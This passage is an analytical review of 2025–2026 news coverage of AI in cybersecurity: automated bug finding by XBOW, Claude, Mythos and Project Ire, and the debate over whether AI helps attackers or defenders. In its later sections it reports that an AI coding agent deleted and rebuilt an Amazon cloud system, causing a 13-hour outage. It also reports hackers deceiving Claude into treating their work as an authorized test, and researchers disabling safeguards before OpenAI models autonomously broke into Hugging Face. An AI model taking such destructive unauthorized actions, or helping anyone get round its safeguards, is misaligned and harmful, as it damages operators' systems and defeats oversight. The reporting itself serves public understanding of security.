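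Critics mostly objected to the kinds of flaws the agent found. Amélie Koran, who has worked in security for Walmart and the federal government, told CyberScoop that its record was largely "surface material" that automation can find. Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, said the flaws varied widely in impact but were all easy to test for and confirm. Others thought it unfair to rank a funded company against individuals, and HackerOne has since split its rankings.

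De Moor denied that the finds were shallow and promised examples of harder ones. The company's post mentions one, a flaw in a Palo Alto Networks remote-access product that affected more than 2,000 machines. The post also gives severity ratings for 885 reports from a 90-day period. It lists 54 as critical and 242 as high, together a third of the total, which is more than the critics' description would suggest. But organizations had resolved or acknowledged only half that many reports, so many of the ratings are for reports that nobody had accepted.

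Ellis's point seems the most important, and it fits XBOW's design. The company could trust its agent only where a program could check the answer, so it leaned toward flaws that could be checked that way.

De Moor said bounties paid less than the agent cost to run. After reaching first place, XBOW stopped pursuing the ranking and focused on testing customers' software before release. By then, a separate search of open-source web applications had produced 174 reports and a backlog of about 650 more. Dolan-Gavitt said the hardest part to automate was finding the maintainers and sending them the reports.

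### Claude Opus 4.6 and open-source code

*Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (Axios, February 5, 2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source code. An Anthropic employee or an outside researcher had validated each one.

Anthropic's account, by Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, supports both statements and describes the method. The team put Claude in a simulated computer with the latest versions of open-source projects and common tools such as debuggers and fuzzers, but gave it no special instructions for using them. The team concentrated on memory errors like the one in ThumbPress, because a crash or a sanitizer's warning reveals them. Claude then removed duplicates and ranked the remaining crashes by severity. Anthropic's researchers checked the first batch and wrote the patches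 by hand, and the company hired outside researchers as the number grew.

One of the three discoveries the team describes resembles Big Sleep's work, except that nobody had suggested the approach to Claude. Claude was examining Ghostscript, which processes PDF files, and had found no flaws by fuzzing or reading the code. It then turned to the project's history, found an earlier security fix, and looked for other places that called the same function, one of which lacked the fix.

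Finding the flaw in CGIF, a library for GIF images, required more understanding. CGIF relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original. GIF compression replaces repeated patterns with short codes from a table of limited size. When the table fills up, the compressor inserts an extra code to clear it. An image designed to keep filling the table can therefore grow when compressed, until it overflows the memory CGIF has set aside. A fuzzer could run every line of CGIF without producing the sequence that causes the overflow.

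Three examples out of 500 is a small sample, and Anthropic chose them. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (2026) made this complaint and added that nothing published showed how to exploit the third flaw, in the smart-card program OpenSC. The maintainers of all three programs patched the flaws, which answers part of the objection. For the other flaws, readers had only Anthropic's word on severity. Patches were just starting to appear, and Axios didn't report how many maintainers had confirmed a flaw.

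Better evidence came a month later from the Firefox browser, because its maker, Mozilla, judged the findings itself. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox for flaws. Claude reported its first flaw after 20 minutes. By the time Anthropic's staff had validated and submitted it, Claude had found 50 more crashes. Mozilla asked for everything in bulk, and Anthropic sent 112 reports. They contained 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Those 14 equal almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox in all of 2025.

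Mozilla had wanted to see crashes whether or not they affected security, so the other 90 reports weren't all false alarms. Still, the ratio shows why the 500 needed checking. A crash is easy to confirm, but someone who knows the program has to decide whether it matters.

Claude was much worse at exploiting the flaws than at finding them. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts and got two exploits that worked, but only in a test version of the browser that lacked some of its normal protections. But Anthropic's next notable model for this work, Mythos Preview, both found and exploited flaws across major operating systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*.

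### Project Ire

In August 2025, Sabin covered Project Ire, Microsoft's agent for identifying malware. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* explains that the agent's main difficulty is that no crash can show that a file is malicious. A program that resists analysis may be malware or a game protecting itself against piracy. Project Ire therefore records the evidence for each conclusion, and a second tool compares its claims with that evidence and with statements from human experts. In one published example, the second tool rejected the agent's claim that part of a file was designed to hinder analysis, but the agent's overall verdict that the file was malicious was still correct.

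Microsoft's exact figures for the test Sabin reported are a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.26. Sabin described the nearly 4,000 test files as flagged by Microsoft Defender, which makes the test sound easier than it was. None of Microsoft's automated tools could classify these files, and they were waiting for a human expert. On an easier set of Windows drivers, precision was 0.98 and recall was 0.83, so the low recall applies to the hardest files rather than to malware in general.

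Microsoft also reported that the agent wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless files, a figure Sabin left out. Together, the three figures imply that a little over half of the files were malicious. In round numbers, the agent caught 580 of 2,200 malicious files and wrongly flagged 70 of 1,800 harmless ones.

Precision depends heavily on that mixture, as it does in Dolan-Gavitt's medical test. Suppose only 1% of 4,000 files were malicious, and the agent caught the same share of malicious files and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless ones as before. It would catch about 10 of the 40 malicious files and raise about 160 false alarms, so its precision would fall from 89% to 6%. The higher figure is useful to an analyst with a pile of suspicious files, but it is a poor guide to how the agent would do on everything on an office computer. Microsoft planned to use the prototype within its Defender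 organization, and it eventually wants the agent to classify files from any source.

### Smaller models for defenders

By July 2026 the companies were also competing on price. In the July 28 issue, Sabin reported that Microsoft and Google had followed Cisco in introducing AI models for particular security tasks. Microsoft introduced MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, its first security model trained in-house, along with a set of new AI agents. Google DeepMind offered Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber through CodeMender, its program for finding and patching vulnerabilities.

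These models are for defenders who can't get access to the most capable systems or can't afford to run them all day. John Flynn, who leads security and privacy at Google DeepMind, told Axios that for such customers "the token cost is insane." AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. Flynn expects defenders to use several small models, each specialized in one task, alongside larger ones. This is plausible, given that XBOW's computing costs exceeded its bounties. A cheap model that checks every change to a program might prevent more harm than an excellent one that a company can afford to run only twice a year.

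That depends on how much the cheap model misses, and the item contains no test results or prices. Under "Yes, but," Sabin wrote that defenders were still cautious about handing security work to autonomous agents. She cited only David Weston there, a Microsoft vice president for AI security. He expected customers to build up trust gradually and said Microsoft still had to "earn the right" to give the agents it sells more independence. Flynn reported "surprising interest" from organizations that couldn't get or afford the larger models, but Sabin quoted none of those organizations.

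## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

On August 12, 2025, just after the big security conferences in Las Vegas, Sabin described an industry divided over how AI was affecting it. Some said defenders still had the advantage, because criminals lacked the money and computing power to build AI tools and language models were still poor at carrying out attacks. Others said criminals were already using openly available models to find vulnerabilities and write malware, and would soon be much better at it.

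### The case for each view

The main argument that AI helps defenders more was the cost of attacking. Michael Sikorski of Palo Alto Networks told Axios that an attack by many AI agents runs up a cloud bill. A month later, the think tank CNAS (2025) judged that AI had, on balance, helped defenders so far. Sabin added that models were bad at noticing when someone was misusing a legitimate tool. But noticing misuse is a defender's job, so that point supports the view that AI helps attackers more.

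The second view relied on models that anyone can download. Shane Caldwell of Dreadnode, which uses AI to test clients' systems, told Axios that many attackers could now run these models on their own machines without an internet connection. No AI company can watch or cut off an attacker who does this. John Watters, chief executive of the security company iCounter, said attackers once used a single known flaw against dozens of organizations but were now using AI to devise a separate attack for each target, so that every victim is the first to face the attack used on it.

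CNAS's report, *Tipping the Scales* (2025), also explained how cost could come to favor attackers. Suppose a thorough AI search of one program costs $2,000. A hospital group that runs 300 programs would need $600,000 to check them all, while an attacker could spend $2,000 on one program and try any flaw it finds on every hospital that uses that program. The program's maker could spend the same $2,000 first and fix the flaw, but the fix would protect only the hospitals that install it.

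According to Sabin, closed-door sessions at the conferences showed that the two sides disagreed mainly about how much AI would improve in the next year. They could therefore agree about the models available in August 2025 and still give opposite advice. Their forecasts were also unusually easy to check later because they covered only a year.

Sabin's story presents both views but leans toward the more pessimistic one. Sabin adopts Watters' metaphor in the opening sentence, warning that a company could be "patient zero," and ends with Watters' prediction of more attacks that investigators have never seen before.

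### From October 2025 to February 2026

Sabin was more alarmed in the special issue of October 25, writing that companies faced a "ticking time bomb" and that hackers were "on the verge" of fully automated attacks. The sources described a milder threat. Sandra Joyce of Google said Chinese hackers were using AI "as a side saddle" in their existing work. Microsoft had found that 54% of people clicked on links in AI-automated phishing emails, compared with 12% for ordinary ones. That is serious, but it isn't an automated break-in. Phil Venables, a venture capitalist and former Google security chief, was sure that governments' hackers would automate whole attacks but didn't know whether it would take three months or twelve.

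The issue ended with "the case for optimism." Wendi Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, said automation had cut the response time of one customer, a manufacturer, from three weeks to 19 minutes. Easterly thought AI could tip the balance toward defenders "if we get that right."

The chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, Nikesh Arora, was gloomier in December. In the interview, which Sabin called partly a sales pitch, he said the company could build any tool, but customers had to let it in and connect everything, which took time. He also admitted that his own staff weren't using AI coding assistants, because the company didn't know what models were behind them, and customers may have had equally good reasons to be slow.

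On December 16, Sabin wrote that autonomous attacks now looked "unavoidable" but "remain out of reach." Attackers still needed special tools, human operators or ways around a model's safeguards. Even the Chinese government hackers Anthropic had exposed in November first had to falsely tell its model, Claude, that it was doing an authorized test. Their campaign fulfilled Mandia's forecast in May that an attack would use AI agents within a year, but it fell short of the full automation described as imminent in October's issue.

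In February 2026, Sabin asked seven former officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled attack would look like. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary, compared one to "several nuclear bombs." Easterly expected "a quiet evolution of familiar tactics amplified by autonomy." Sabin's own summary was closer to Easterly's answer. Sabin wrote that AI could turn manageable intrusions into large crises just by speeding up and multiplying attackers' existing methods.

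### Mythos and GPT-5.4-Cyber

The next month, *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a column by other Axios writers, called Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model "a hacker's dream weapon." It reported that Anthropic was privately warning officials the model made large-scale attacks much more likely in 2026.

On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would give the model, Mythos Preview, to selected defenders rather than release it generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists launch partners including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and says more than 40 other organizations also got access. The company promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It reported that Mythos had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including a 16-year-old flaw in the video program FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem. Anthropic also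 reported that the model had combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine.

OpenAI followed a week later with GPT-5.4-Cyber, also for vetted partners. On April 21, Sabin reported that early users found the two models faster than earlier ones, able to handle more code and much better at turning a flaw into a working exploit, though not radically more capable. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos completed 73% of expert-level tasks and, in some runs, all 32 steps of a simulated network takeover. Isaac Evans, whose company Semgrep had an OpenAI grant to test GPT-5.4-Cyber, said the model had once proved that a supposed false alarm was a real vulnerability. That ability would help with the false positives that make AI bug reports take so much work to check.

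The story's most dramatic quotation came from Andrew Rubin, chief executive of the security company Illumio, who said that when attackers move at machine speed and defenders at human speed, "it's game over." Axios later corrected the story to explain that Rubin hadn't used Mythos himself and was drawing on conversations with industry peers. The correction doesn't undermine the story's main finding, which rests on calmer comments from people at Cisco, Zscaler and Semgrep, whose companies were using or testing the models.

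Sabin wrote that not all companies, or even attackers, could afford the tokens needed to run these models. The institute had used 100 million tokens in some tests. At Anthropic's prices for Mythos Preview, those would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the mix of input and output. A small company might struggle to pay that for each of its systems, but a successful ransomware gang could easily afford it.

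### How criminals use AI

In May 2026 Google reported what may be the first known case of criminals using AI both to find a zero-day and to build an exploit for it. The flaw would have let them bypass a second login check in a widely used open-source system. Google said it had told the software's maintainers about the flaw and that the attempt had failed.

Google inferred the use of AI largely from the attackers' code, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns*. The code had overly detailed comments, a made-up severity score and other features typical of language models' output. These are good reasons to think a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then used a model to help write the code. Axios kept Google's "may be" in its first sentence and explained the inference further down. Under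 "Why it matters," though, it wrote that the day when AI accelerates attacks "appears to be here."

Other claims that AI helped attackers rest on even weaker evidence. When hackers broke into the cloud company Vercel in April, its chief executive said publicly that he strongly suspected AI had helped them, because they had moved so fast. Better evidence comes from AI companies' own records of misuse. Anthropic analyzed 13,873 observations of malicious activity and could place every one in an existing catalogue of attackers' techniques. But the catalogue had no entries for the behaviors that distinguished the most dangerous users and determined how fast and how widely they worked. This agrees with Easterly's forecast and with what Sabin's early users said about speed.

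### Ordinary defenses, patching and Hugging Face

By June the US government had restricted access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models, and smaller companies were asking how to defend themselves without them. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* said that cheaper models and ordinary precautions would be enough for many of them. Of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, the security company Aisle had found six and Mythos Preview one. Aisle's result shows that a smaller company can compete, but the counts don't show whose system is better because Axios didn't report how long each had searched.

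The argument for ordinary precautions is stronger. Axios cited Verizon's finding that about a quarter of attacks on companies with fewer than 1,000 employees exploited a vulnerability. Faster patching would do little against the other three quarters, many of which probably began with a stolen password or a deceived employee. Morgan Adamski of the consulting firm PwC recommended tighter control over who can access which data, and better management of identities and vulnerabilities.

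In July, Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 vulnerabilities, a record. Axios reported that month that experts expected defenders to be at a disadvantage for the next two to three years, because attackers would start automating before defenders saw gains from AI. The experts expected AI eventually to patch flaws on its own and write code that has none. The story also said that defenders now wanted AI to help them decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, rather than to find them.

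The Hugging Face break-in the same month came closest to the automated attack that people had been predicting. During a test, OpenAI's models carried out a multistep attack on a real company by themselves. In the July 28 issue, Sabin called the break-in "the warning shot defenders have been afraid was coming." Sabin cited a Reuters report that OpenAI didn't notice until after someone had alerted the FBI, and a Bloomberg report that the models did in hours what would have taken a person weeks.

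Sabin noted that researchers had switched off the models' safeguards, which matters for judging OpenAI's released products but is less reassuring about attackers. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told Axios that removing the safeguards from a downloadable model was "trivial," and experts expected such models to match the attack within months. The think tank Aspen Digital found that downloadable models, when paired with good software, were approaching the performance of Anthropic's and other closed models. But under "Reality check," Sabin also cited Andrew Jones of Adaptive Security, who said that limiting what AI agents can reach and logging what they do would help against many of these tactics.

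In August 2025 Sabin gave the price of computing as a reason attackers lagged. By the summer of 2026 it was mostly a reason defenders lagged, as *Tipping the Scales* had warned, and companies were selling defenders small security models as a remedy. Sabin described attacks carried out by AI alone as "out of reach" in December, but reported a completed one in July. Her sources' advice changed much less. They kept recommending careful control of access and faster patching, and they kept predicting that the worst attacks were a few months or a year away.

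### More flaws, and how many attackers use

Organizations publish vulnerabilities under numbers from a shared public register, which makes them easy to count. The Record reported that Google counted 5,045 in January 2026 and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026). By November 18, the year's total had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026), more than double the 2025 figure (Jørgenrud, 2026). In September, experts had expected only 96,000 by the end of December.

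These totals show no sign that the growth in new entries has peaked. The public scoreboard Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 in the first eight months. To reach 100,000 by mid-November, the register would have had to add another 42,000 in eleven weeks, or about 16,000 a month, which is 50% more than in August. The two sources may count slightly differently, but probably not by enough to hide a decline. AI doesn't account for all of the growth, since the register now lets more organizations issue numbers.

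Far fewer of these flaws lead to attacks. The security company VulnCheck lists vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and Garrity (2026) compared the first half of 2026 with 2025 in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*. The 1.9% in the table comes from VulnCheck's summary of the same research, *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026).

| Measure | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
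| Newly exploited flaws as a share of flaws published | 1.9% (first half) | 1.4% |
| Exploited flaws that attackers used by the day of publication | 28.9% | 23.4% |
| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication | 194 (comparable period) | about 200 |
| Median time from publication to evidence of exploitation | 120 days | 80 days |

The share in the first row fell because the number of published flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose 10%. For ThumbPress's users, the number of dangerous flaws would therefore rise slightly, and those flaws would be harder to pick out among many more harmless ones. VulnCheck has an interest in this conclusion because it sells help with picking them out, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that.

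Garrity also traced 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* concluded in its headline that "the threat level has not changed," which goes too far. The 1,061 flaws are ones that researchers reported, so they leave out any that criminals found with AI and kept secret. The figure also can't show whether attackers used AI to write exploits for flaws found without it.

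Google's data suggest that this second use is growing. It counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, against 127 in all of 2025, which is about 66% more per month. (Zero Day Clock counted 674 in the same months because it includes older flaws that a catalogue has only now listed.) Google attributes the increase to attackers quickly exploiting known, serious flaws, rather than to a surge in zero-days. It thinks they may be using AI to compare old and new versions of a program to find what a patch fixed. A security company's AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were using it within a week.

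This evidence counts against Watters' prediction that attackers would devise a new attack for each victim. Six groups used the same BeyondTrust flaw. In the first week of September 2026, some of the vulnerabilities that attackers tried on decoy systems had been published between 2017 and 2019.

### The patching backlog

Project Glasswing has found flaws faster than people have reported and patched them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says Mythos found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the project's first month. By May 22 Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, who had confirmed patches for 97. That low number is understandable only six weeks after the launch. But Garrity found that Anthropic hadn't updated its public list since May, although more than 150 findings had passed the company's own deadline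 for disclosure. He could find 126 Glasswing flaws in the published register, and attackers had used one of them.

Aspen Digital concluded that the new models had made it faster to find flaws but not to fix them. The PHP flaws that Sabin covered in October fit this conclusion well, because a patch already existed and the urgent problem was installing it.

Rushing to install updates is also risky. In February Sabin cited a Financial Times report that an AI coding agent had taken down part of Amazon's cloud service for 13 hours after deciding to delete and rebuild the system it was working on. The clinic's contractor wants to test updates first to catch this kind of mistake, although the agent wasn't installing a security patch.

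In June, a panel convened by the US National Academies made the same distinction between finding and fixing flaws. In its report, *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), the panel judged that AI would probably favor attackers in the near term. AI can help attackers find flaws and deceive people faster, whereas defenders have to coordinate several teams and install patches carefully to avoid breaking something. Probably few of the panel's members had products to sell, unlike most of Sabin's sources, though Giovanni Vigna, a co-author of the report, directs the ACTION AI Institute and has ties to an AIxCC finalist.

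The panel reasoned from how attackers and defenders work, and it acknowledged that no widely accepted way exists to measure how well AI does either job. The exploitation figures for 2026 are consistent with a modest advantage for attackers so far. An earlier study, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), listed 44 possible effects of AI on cyber conflict and found the field too varied for a single answer.

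The National Academies expected that defenders could gain the advantage over a longer period, because they can see their own systems in a way attackers can't. AI could use that view to continuously look for flaws, patch them and watch for intruders, which most organizations now do only periodically. The panel thought restricting access to the best models would help only temporarily. Anthropic has since loosened its own restrictions, and in October it opened its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who pass its checks.
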